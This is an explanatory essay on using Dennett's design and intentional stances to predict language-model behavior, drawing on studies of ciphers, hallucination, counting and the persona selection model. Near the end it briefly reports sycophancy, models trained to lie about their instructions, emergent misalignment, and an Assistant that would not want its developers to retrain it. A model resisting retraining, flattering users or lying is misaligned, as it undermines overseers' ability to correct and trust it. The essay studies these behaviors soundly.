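# Dennett's design stance and the prediction of AI behavior

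## Dennett's three stances and what "design" means for a trained model

The design stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by assuming that the system, or each of its parts, will do what it is designed to do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named it and distinguished it from two other strategies. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the system's physical state and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires to the system and assumes that it will act rationally on them. Dennett applied the three stances to thermostats, chess computers, animals and human beings, and philosophers now also apply them to artificial intelligence.

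Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are an awkward case for the design stance. Like other artifacts, they are built for a purpose, and the companies that build them write down how they should behave. But nobody writes the steps a model follows to reach an answer. These emerge from training, and developers only partly understand them. We therefore need to say what a model's design is before we can ask how well we can predict its behavior from that design.

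### The chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced the stances with the example of a person who plays chess against a computer and wants to know its next move. A player who knows exactly how the machine works, including its program, can predict its reply to any move by following the program's instructions. This is prediction from the design stance, and it depends on the notion of function, or what a part is for. The player divides the machine into functional parts and assumes that each one does its job. The parts can be strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers at a lower level, or transistors and switches at a level below that.

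Predictions from the design stance take little effort because they do not depend on what the parts are made of. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, noted that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But the design stance predicts only designed behavior. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, one can no longer predict what it will do from its design and has to use physics instead.

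One can predict a breakdown only from the physical stance. Predicting the chess computer's move this way would mean tracing the energy of each keystroke through the whole machine until it printed a move. Dennett thought this possible in principle but absurd in practice, because there are far too many physical variables. People mostly reserve the physical stance for failures with a simple and visible cause, such as a computer that doesn't respond because it is unplugged or flooded.

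Neither method worked on the best chess programs of the day, which had become, in Dennett's words, "too complex for even their own designers" to predict from the design stance. The player can still work out the machine's best move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect it to make that move. This is the intentional stance. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is a good one, so that the machine will find the rational move.

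Both assumptions can fail. The machine may break down, which would also spoil a prediction from the design stance, or it may work as built but have a flawed design. The player may also not know what information the machine has, such as whether it takes account of the player's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. The position may have no single best move, or the player may be worse at chess than the computer and unable to find the move it will find. Dennett called such predictions precarious, but credited the programmers of the time with making them come true often enough to be useful.

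Which stance to take depends on one's purpose. Dennett assigned the intentional stance to the machine's opponent, the design stance to its redesigner and the physical stance to its repairman, and he saw no inconsistency in one person switching between them. The opponent needs to predict the next move and doesn't need to know about the wiring. The redesigner has to know what each part does in order to change it, and the repairman has to find the part that has stopped working. Choosing a stance doesn't commit anyone to a view about whether the machine really has beliefs. The calculation is the same whether one calls what one ascribes to it beliefs or "information" and "goal-specifications".

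*True Believers*, which became a chapter of Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), turns the opponent's method into a general procedure of four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

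Dennett's rule of thumb for the second step is to assume that the system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. Ascribing false beliefs, or strange or self-destructive desires, requires a special explanation of how the system acquired them. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the evidence requires.

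Dennett's 1971 paper illustrates the procedure with a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at the other. The mouse wants to eat and to avoid the cat, so we predict it will go for the cheese. Dennett remarked that this prediction doesn't require knowing how the mouse was trained. That is a considerable advantage when the training is unknown or too complicated to follow, but the prediction can fail if the training taught the mouse to do something a rational mouse would not.

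The intentional stance often rules out most actions without identifying the one an agent will take. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable. Similarly, we cannot predict a stockbroker's exact trades, but we may be confident that the broker will not buy utilities today. Dennett also required the stance to give us predictive power we did not already have. This excludes explaining a lectern's not moving by claiming that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Everyone already knew that it would not move, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. The same requirement applies when someone explains a chatbot's answer by a desire ascribed to it afterwards.

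### What fixes a function

The design stance relies on an artifact's functions, which the chess example takes for granted because nobody disputes what a chess computer is for. The functions of other artifacts can be disputed. *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (Dennett, 1990) argues that the maker does not settle what an artifact is for. The argument borrows from literary criticism, where many critics deny that an author's opinion decides what a poem means. An inventor is likewise "just another user" of the invention, usually well informed about it but open to correction. People buy old sad-irons, the heavy flatirons used before electricity, as doorstops or bookends. Compared with other products now on the market, they are much better in those roles than as irons. Someone who sincerely tries to make a new kind of alarm clock may produce something that is at best a paperweight.

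An object's function is judged mostly by how well the object would perform it, if the maker's intention does not decide the matter. The Antikythera mechanism, a mass of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, was almost certainly a planetarium. Dennett cited as evidence that it would have been a good one, since calculations from the gears accurately give the planets' motions as people then understood them. By the same reasoning, if a gadget would pit cherries badly, there is reason to doubt that it is a cherry-pitter.

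In an example close to the present subject, Dennett imagined a robot, built to preserve itself in a changing environment, that does something ambiguous. An observer can ask what the robot ought to have meant, judging by what would serve it well. If that gives no stable answer, the observer can ask the designers. But they may have lost the blueprints or, worse, the robot's design may have changed in response to its surroundings in ways they did not foresee and can no longer decipher. Their opinion is then valuable evidence, but it cannot settle the question. Dennett also made the stronger claim that there need not be a single right answer to what a thing is for. The point about the robot is enough for prediction, and one can accept it while doubting the stronger claim.

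Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, noticed that Dennett does not exclude designers' intentions as firmly as the 1990 essay suggests. The player who predicts the chess computer from its program seems to rely on what the programmers meant it to do, and Dennett's biological examples are full of a "Mother Nature" who has reasons for her designs. They also report an objection by the philosophers Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen. Psychological experiments indicate that people do weigh the maker's intentions when they judge what an artifact is for, and archaeologists can make mistakes if they ignore those intentions. Certain Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper would work as electric cells, so anyone judging by performance alone would have to call them batteries. A rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls, which their makers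 believed the two metals would protect against divine terror.

Vermaas and colleagues' remedy is to split the design stance in two. In the *teleological design stance*, the predictor assigns a purpose to the thing and functions to its parts, and assumes nothing about a designer. Investigators of a gas explosion do this when they say that an electrical switch functioned as a detonator, although nobody designed it to detonate anything. In the *intentional designer stance*, the predictor assumes that a rational designer gave the thing its purpose and functions, and tries to recover that designer's goals and beliefs. Shopping software that asks a European customer for a state as well as a country looks irrational until one supposes a designer with particular beliefs about addresses. The split changes what one should do after a failed prediction. In Dennett's original scheme, one falls back on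 physics when the design stance fails. Vermaas and colleagues also allow one to ask what the designer had in mind.

Dennett's phrase is also ambiguous about how much of the design one has to know. The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan, who holds that intentional prediction itself rests on design, observed in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that the phrase covers both knowing *what* a thing is designed to do and knowing *how* it is designed to do it. Someone who knows what a smoke alarm is for can expect it to sound when there is smoke, without knowing what is inside it. Predicting a chess computer requires at least some knowledge of how it works, because knowing that it is designed to win hardly guarantees that it will and does not reveal its next move.

 

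Millikan adds that even a description of the "how" describes what the makers intended. A clothes dryer's circuit diagram shows how the dryer is supposed to work, and it is useful in a repair because the dryer may no longer work that way. Language models are at the chess computer's end of this range. Knowing that a company built its model to give helpful and accurate answers supports a reasonable guess about easy questions, but it helps very little in predicting which answers will be wrong.

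### Design in a trained model

Developers train a language model in two main phases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict how a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation, continues from its opening. Whenever it errs, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model continues text and is only a rudimentary assistant. In post-training, the developers adjust the weights further using dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. They may train the model on specially chosen examples, reward replies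 that human judges prefer, or reward answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming.

In one sense, the developers know a trained model's design completely. They chose the network's architecture, can list every weight, and can compute the response to any input by running the model. For the chess computer, this would be like knowing the design at the level of multipliers and dividers, but not at the level of strategy-generators and consequence-testers. Dennett noted in 1971 that a diagram with no information about the functions of its elements is not a design at all, and a list of weights is such a diagram. The chess programmers could not foresee how their machines would play, but they had written the parts, whereas nobody wrote the corresponding parts of a language model.

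Perhaps training can supply the missing functions, as natural selection does for hearts and eyes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein treat training as a form of artificial selection. On this view, the function of a configuration of weights is the part it plays in minimizing the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on Nicholas Shea's related idea that an outcome counts as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the system's disposition to produce it. Since pretraining and post-training reinforce different things, a model that has undergone both may be subject to two standards of success.

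*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more hesitant about whether training gives language models functions. Models clearly undergo something like learning, the paper argues, but it is less clear that they undergo the kind of selection that confers functions. The paper also distinguishes a model's proximate function from ultimate functions that involve the world, such as describing it accurately. Whether models have functions matters more to a theory of meaning than to a forecaster, because training shapes behavior whether or not it confers functions in the strict philosophical sense. The forecaster's problem is that how some weights helped reduce the loss explains why they have their values, but doesn't settle what they will do with an input unlike any in training.

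For a language model, then, "design" can refer to the specification, the training task or the learned mechanism. This is a working distinction for this report, and neither Dennett nor the commentators above draw it.

The *specification* is the developers' statement of how they want the model to behave. Someone who predicts the model's behavior from it takes the intentional designer stance of Vermaas and colleagues. The *training task* is the objective and the data on which the developers optimized the model. It may depart from the specification, because developers can reward only what they can measure. The *learned mechanism* is the set of working parts that training produced inside the network, together with what each part does. In Millikan's terms, the specification and the training task both concern what the model is designed to do, while the mechanism concerns how it does it. Researchers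 have to work out the mechanism after training by examining the network, because it doesn't come with a diagram as a dryer does.

A question about a birthday shows how the three differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. If the model's specification tells it to follow instructions and admit ignorance, a forecaster who relies on the specification will expect no date.

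The training task suggests that the model will guess instead. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so a model optimized for such tests should guess however small *p* is. Pretraining also favors guessing. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. When asked for one person's birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave dates in July, June and January, but the correct date is in autumn. These answers are malfunctions under the specification, and the design stance cannot foresee malfunctions, but they are the designed behavior under the training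 task.

Knowledge of the mechanism can yield another prediction. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of one of Anthropic's Claude models, describes a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default, unless other parts of the network detect a familiar name and switch the circuit off. On that account, the model should guess when it recognizes the person but lacks the fact, and decline when it doesn't know the name. Based on the scoring rule, one would expect it to guess in both cases, and based on the specification, to decline in both. The three wrong dates cannot confirm the circuit because they come from different models with different training. Testing it would require asking the Claude model the same question about a famous person and about a stranger.

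## The view that training is the best guide to behavior

The birthday question is a small example of predicting a model's mistakes from the way its developers trained it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of prediction into a general method, which they call the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. The approach comes from cognitive science, where researchers often try to understand a mind through the problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcracker, for instance, buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later, so one would expect it to have a good spatial memory. In tests, nutcrackers do outperform scrub jays, a related species that relies much less on stored seeds.

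For a language model, the forecaster describes the training task, the training data and the network's architecture. In 2023 these were next-word prediction, Internet text and the transformer, the standard neural network for language. The forecaster then asks what habits would help the model at its training task, and in what other uses those habits would do harm. McCoy and colleagues compare the harm to human back pain, which some biologists attribute to walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the method as computational-level analysis, the vision scientist David Marr's term for studying what problem a system solves before asking how it solves it.

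McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from their description. A model should do better at tasks that are common in Internet text than at equally complex tasks that are rare. It should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer. The likelihood of the input should also affect performance, but less than the likelihood of the answer.

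The prediction about likely answers is the surprising one, and it rests on Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

In a task such as decoding a cipher, only one output fits the input, so *P*(input | output) is zero for every other candidate and it shouldn't matter how common the right answer is. But a trained network only estimates these probabilities, and it will give some weight to wrong answers that are close to the right one. Suppose it assigns the right sentence a likelihood of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.1. If the wrong sentence is a hundred times more common in ordinary text, it ends up about 17 times as probable as the right one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does.

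### The cipher experiments

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A shift of 12 has no such use and is over a hundred times rarer in Internet text. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, correctly decoded a message shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence shifted by 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

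Anyone who took the intentional stance, and assumed that GPT-4 knew the rule and wanted to decode the message, would have expected two correct answers. The rule is to count back a given number of letters, and a person who can count back 13 can count back 12. The prompt included the number, so GPT-4 had the information it needed. One could say afterwards that GPT-4 knew only the rule for 13, but someone who knew the frequencies had reason to expect the failure beforehand.

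The results for all 25 possible shifts fit the same explanation. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, the usual textbook illustration, and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and under 3% with any other shift, including 2. Difficulty can't explain this, since a shift of 2 is surely no harder than a shift of 3. It remains unclear why GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3 than on 13, which was by far the most common shift in the text sample the researchers checked. They suspect that its training data differed from their sample.

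The full study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including reversing lists, forming acronyms, counting and multiplying. To vary the likelihood of the answer, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the result into nonsense. GPT-4's accuracy at decoding text whose letters had been shifted 13 places fell from 51% on the likely sentences to 13% on the unlikely ones. In sorting, GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical order and 32% on reverse alphabetical order, which is about 150 times less common online. Sorting numbers served as a control, since ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending.

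These claims are about what is harder for a model, and McCoy and colleagues did not say that any of the tasks was impossible. They asked the models for answers directly and expected better prompting to raise the scores.

### Retests on newer models

GPT-4 and o1, its successor in these tests, are both now old models. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 decoded 92% of ciphers with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. It did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But o1 still generated far more text when forming a second-letter acronym than an ordinary one. When the researchers made sorting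 harder by using only words that begin with *i*, alphabetical order was again easier for o1 than reverse order.

The original cipher failure has since largely disappeared. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) used shift ciphers to test a prompting technique. With an ordinary request to reason in steps, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of seven-letter words across all 25 shifts, and the reasoning model o3-mini reached 98.4% at its highest setting. However, all the words were likely ones, so the test doesn't show whether unlikely answers are still harder.

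In more recent models, the same tendency is clearest when a question resembles a famous one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven leading models solved 25 well-known logic puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse than people on altered versions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. Some models did better when the altered puzzle was also moved to a new setting, which suggests that the familiar wording was misleading them. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports tests with riddles changed to remove the trick. In about 78% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 still reasoned as if there were a trick, as did GPT-5.4 in about 68%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception.

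Architecture can also explain failures that would puzzle someone who assumes the model understands the request. Leading models in mid-2026 still made mistakes when asked to repeat a string of zeros and ones, and on longer strings their accuracy often fell well below 50%. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) traces this to positional encoding, the way a network represents each token's position in a text. A string of zeros and ones contains many repeated stretches, so the model can easily lose track of which position it is copying. Models with an encoding that makes it easier to match corresponding positions in the original and the copy did much better.

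Programming shows both the strength of the approach and a limit. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models the same 80 problems in Python and in five deliberately odd languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved every problem in Python but at most about 11% in any of the odd languages. Rarity is only part of the reason, because the inventors of these languages meant them to be hard to use. The scores also don't follow rarity closely. The public code site GitHub lists 86 projects for Befunge-98 and 125 for Whitespace, yet of the five languages, models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace.

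Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, found, however, that when the models could run and correct their code without limit, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the languages and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Both often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Opus solved 27. A forecaster who relied on the frequencies alone would have correctly predicted that writing directly in the unfamiliar languages would be hard, but would have been badly wrong about the final scores, because the models could use Python, their strongest language, to generate the code.

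### Whether rationality needs a design behind it

Someone who expects GPT-4 to undo a shift of 12 because it has undone a shift of 13 is projecting that competence onto a new case. Millikan explains when such a projection is justified. Someone who takes the intentional stance has watched a system act rationally several times and expects it to continue. Millikan compares this to seeing only the corner of a large sheet of paper, with marks that resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. It would be foolish to conclude that the rest of the sheet shows the rest of Stockholm, unless one supposed that somebody had drawn a map. Similarly, she argues, a run of apparently rational behavior supports a forecast only if natural selection or a designer shaped the system to be rational. On her account, the observer infers a design from the behavior and then infers further behavior from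 the design, usually without noticing the intermediate step.

The design also limits where the forecast applies. Millikan holds that each rational animal can use only certain kinds of information, under conditions that were common where its ancestors lived. For example, if an optician's device shows each eye a different picture, a person with good eyes may see a single object that is in neither picture. She remarks that a machine's skill at chess is no reason to think it will avoid harmful magnetic fields.

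Her argument implies that success on the cipher with a shift of 13 supports a forecast of success with a shift of 12 only if training favored the general rule. Pretraining included many examples of 13 and very few of 12, so the forecast had little support. The developers of o1 rewarded it for working through reasoning problems, which made the same forecast much safer.

As Millikan reports Dennett's view, the intentional stance is more basic than the design stance, because we interpret any design, including nature's, by asking what a reasonable designer would have been trying to do. He described the intentional stance as "a limiting case of the design stance", in which one assumes only that the design, whatever it is, is optimal. Millikan objects that an optimal design need not be a rational one. A tortoise's shell has helped tortoises outlast most other large animals, but tortoises are not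 clever. She adds that natural selection has no beliefs to interpret, so biologists can work out what it selected for without taking the intentional stance towards it.

Millikan's view seems stronger than Dennett's for predicting language models, since the cipher results depend on a training history that observing a few successes would not reveal. But Dennett's point about interpretation has some merit. A record of the training shows which outputs earned a reward, but not whether the reward favored a general rule or a memory of common cases. McCoy and colleagues had to fill that gap by working out what a good predictor with imperfect estimates would do. That is an assumption about how well the system suits its task, much like Dennett's, although it involves no beliefs or desires.

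### "Just a next-token predictor"

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, put the strongest emphasis on pretraining. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argued that a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, and so is "the Shire" when the text is about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. Armstrong was a real person and Frodo is a character in a novel, which matters to the user but plays no part in the task of continuing the text. Shanahan added that this remains true after developers fine-tune the model. A forecaster who accepts the argument will expect errors wherever the true answer differs from what people usually write.

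Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reply that calling the model a next-token predictor names the wrong design. They ask why a hard-nosed description should stop at tokens, when the machine could equally be described as "just" multiplying numbers. The model is called a next-token predictor because its developers optimized it to predict tokens. But developers then optimize it to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it becomes a question-answerer and an adviser.

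Grzankowski and colleagues compare language models with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colors and molds and sold it as a toy, so it is now a toy. WD-40 began as a spray for driving water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company has reworked the basic formula for that use, so Grzankowski and colleagues hold that it is still a water displacer. Dennett, who gave less weight to a maker's purposes, would presumably have been more willing to call it a lubricant. Either way, language models resemble Play-Doh, because their makers changed the product itself to suit the new use.

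How we describe a model affects what we can predict about it. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so we can't work out from that alone which of them is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Grzankowski and colleagues also compare this with biology, where some theorists tried to explain evolution entirely through competition among genes. That account misses much of what happens, because genes succeed or fail as parts of whole genomes and organisms. Similarly, a language model produces one token at a time, but it does so well only because it has learned how the many tokens in a passage relate to each other.

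Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives a technical reason to agree with them. Fine-tuning alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable filter over a neutral core, as people sometimes imagine. The finished product may also search documents or run code, as the programming experiments showed, and nobody could infer that from the pretraining objective.

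Shanahan (2024) withdraws the stronger reading of his argument in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He explains that he never meant words such as "just" and "really" to settle what these systems are, and he would now write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it. He was concerned with the proper use of words like "belief", which he thinks fit a system better as it gains vision, tools or a robot body. On this reading, the argument is a warning against assuming that a model works as a person does, and someone who accepts it can still count the later training as part of the design.

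In 2023, McCoy and colleagues left fine-tuning aside because pretraining took much longer, but they said that a complete analysis would have to include it. After testing o1, they concluded that such an analysis must consider every kind of optimization that developers have applied. Models may therefore be more than next-word predictors, but their training can still be used to predict their behavior if all of it is considered. On McCoy and colleagues' account, training in reasoning explains why o1 improved so much on ciphers and acronyms, and pretraining explains why it still had trouble with unlikely answers.

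If we accept this answer, the approach can no longer predict how large either effect will be when two kinds of training pull in different directions. A score of 47% on the hardest ciphers fits the theory, but 30% or 80% would have fitted it as well. The theory does rule out a model that is reliably better at rare tasks than at common ones of the same difficulty, and no such model appeared in these experiments.

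### Predicting from the learned mechanism

Researchers can narrow the forecast by looking at what training produced inside the network. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) did this with models that accept both images and text. They made 554 pairs of images that differ in a single count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and asked 16 models to count the feature that varied. People were right about 98% of the time on both kinds of image. Without reasoning first, the models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered images, they gave the usual number. Letting four of the models reason first raised their scores by only about four points.

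A forecaster could have guessed most of this from the training data, in which nearly every rabbit has two ears. The researchers also looked inside the models at attention, the mechanism transformers use to set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. When the models wrongly gave the usual number, they attended less to the relevant ears or legs, although their internal activity contained some of the evidence needed for the right answer. When the researchers strengthened attention to those regions, the bias shrank. From the training data, we can forecast that altered pictures will cause errors on average. By measuring attention, we might also be able to predict which particular pictures a model will get wrong, though Alzahrani and colleagues aimed to diagnose errors and did not test such forecasts.

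Millikan might not accept this as prediction from design, because a measurement of attention describes what the network does, not what it is supposed to do. But Alzahrani and colleagues also treat attention as having a function, which is to bring the relevant part of the picture to bear on the answer, and they judge that the models underuse the evidence they have. That judgment makes no sense in purely physical terms, because electrical currents have no function that they could fail to perform. It belongs to the teleological design stance of Vermaas and colleagues, which does not require a designer. Someone who strengthens one part of the network to change the answer is doing what Dennett’s redesigner does.

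This kind of forecast can be made only after the model exists, and only with access to its weights. Two of the 16 models, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, were available to the researchers only through their makers' online services. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal images, 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the altered ones. Outsiders could not examine its attention to find out why.

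## The view that beliefs, goals and character are the better guide

Outsiders can talk to Sonnet 5 but cannot examine the attention inside it. Most people who use a chatbot predict its answers much as they would predict a person's. Frankish (2024) argues in *What are large language models doing?* that this is the only practical method. The physical stance is unworkable for a network with billions of parameters. The design stance lets us expect a suitable reply, because developers trained the chatbot to converse as people do, but it doesn't let us predict what the reply will be.

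Frankish asks us to imagine a chatbot trained in a language we don't know. We could still predict that its replies would be suitable, but not what their content would be, because we wouldn't understand the questions. He argues that to predict content, we have to treat the input as a meaningful question and the model as having beliefs about the question's subject.

### One belief, many answers

Frankish tried this by asking ChatGPT 3.5 about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac. The model answered that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in 1850 in Berdychiv, a town in Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and the model answered that he was not. When asked where the bride was and whether Berdychiv had any emotional significance for Balzac, it answered that Hańska was in Berdychiv too and that the town mattered to him because he married there. Finally, Frankish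 asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favorite author and she wants to visit the town where her favorite author got married. The model answered that she should go to Berdychiv.

Anyone who ascribed to the model just one belief about Balzac, that he married in Berdychiv, and ordinary knowledge of weddings could have predicted the gist of all these answers. They couldn't have predicted the exact words, but Frankish points out that the intentional stance doesn't predict people's exact words either.

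The forecaster still has to know which belief to ascribe. In another of Frankish's trials, the model wrongly answered that Balzac married in Paris, so Dennett's rule of assuming that the system believes the relevant truths would have failed. The method works best after the model's first answer, which the forecaster can use to predict the rest. For the first answer, the training data may be a better guide, since Kalai and colleagues' work on birthdays would lead us to expect errors on obscure facts.

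### The chat game

Predicting a rational agent also requires knowing what it wants. Dennett ascribes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, but Frankish argues that language models have no needs. They don't have to sustain themselves, reproduce or live with others, so he sees no reason to ascribe to them a desire to inform, advise or comfort anyone. A chess computer doesn't play for fun or the thrill of competition either, and the simplest assumption is that it just wants to play chess.

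By analogy, Frankish proposes that a language model wants to play what he calls the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. Frankish takes these standards from the philosopher Paul Grice: a reply should be suitably informative, true or well supported, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules for a session. For example, asking for a story relaxes the rule about truth, and asking for verse changes the rule about manner.

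On this account, ChatGPT names Berdychiv because it believes that Balzac married there and that this is relevant, and because it wants to make a good move. It has millions of beliefs but only one basic desire, which makes it, in Frankish's words, "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". According to Frankish, Dennett approved of this approach.

Frankish also considers whether we could say that the model wants to predict the next word. To forecast the Balzac conversation from that desire, we would have to ascribe a huge number of detailed beliefs about which words follow which in context. He concludes that this would have no significant advantage over the design stance and, given how developers train the models, would effectively be the design stance. The belief about Berdychiv, by contrast, is worth ascribing because it is short and helps predict many answers.

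But Frankish identifies the model's one desire by asking what its developers trained it to do, and he treats the later training on human feedback as practice at the chat game. His forecaster therefore uses the design stance to find the model's goal and the intentional stance to work out its moves.

Newer systems make it harder to claim that a language model has only one desire. Frankish ascribes many desires to people because their speech fits into a much larger pattern of behavior. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, now have such behavior too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how they break an objective into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Someone predicting what an agent will do after a failed test will reason from the goal of making the program work. One could still call the agent's work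 a chat game whose rules the user has set, but a desire to chat adds nothing to that prediction.

### Within a single conversation

If a model says in one conversation that Balzac married in Berdychiv and in another that he married in Paris, no single belief would predict both answers. A defender of the intentional stance can respond by applying it to one conversation at a time, ascribing beliefs and goals to whatever is answering in that conversation without claiming that it has a lasting self. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that each session might produce a separate agent. On this view, the agent playing chess with a user today would want to win and would have no interest in the poetry the user requested yesterday.

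Much everyday use of chatbots works this way. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) imagine a programmer who notices that Google's model Gemini is confused because it "thinks" the project uses one software tool when it uses another. The programmer decides to name the right tool in the next prompt and try again. Knowing about the network's layers or the chips it runs on would not have helped.

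The same user may still need the design stance for other purposes. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, is an example. A user taking the intentional stance can predict which opinions the model will endorse by treating it like a conversation partner who works out what the user thinks and tries to please. The design stance helps the developer decide what to change, because it traces the tendency to training on human ratings, which reward satisfying the user more than telling the truth.

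Hallucination, in which a model makes up a plausible answer, also has two explanations. One is that the model acts like a person who doesn't know the answer and has a reason not to admit it, and the other is that similar answers reduced the loss in training. Dennett's chess player similarly relies on the first kind of explanation, and his redesigner on the second.

The two explanations of sycophancy can also lead to different forecasts. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an obviously skeptical owner, the simpler explanation, that it learned a habit, becomes more likely. Similarly, a chatbot that is trying to please should stop flattering a user who clearly hates flattery, while one with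 a trained habit may continue.

### The assistant as a character

Treating each conversation separately doesn't explain why a chatbot behaves so similarly across millions of them. Marks and colleagues explain this with what they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, a network has to continue texts about all kinds of people. In one of their example stories, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the network has to represent what David knows and wants. It thus learns to portray many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

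The Assistant is therefore distinct from the network, just as David is distinct from the author of the story. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. For example, someone who knows that the Assistant prefers not to answer harmful requests can predict that it will also not want its developers to retrain it to answer them.

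The theory also predicts how training will change the character. For each training example, the forecaster asks what sort of person would give this reply to this input, and expects the Assistant to become more like that person. Suppose developers want a model to keep its instructions confidential. If they train it to claim that it doesn't know the instructions, they should expect the character to become more willing to lie in general. Training it to say that it can't reveal them should not have this effect. Marks and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to bad behavior elsewhere.

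Some of their evidence comes from how models generalize. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. They gave it no examples of German answers, but when they told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. One would expect this if facts about a character shape how the network portrays it.

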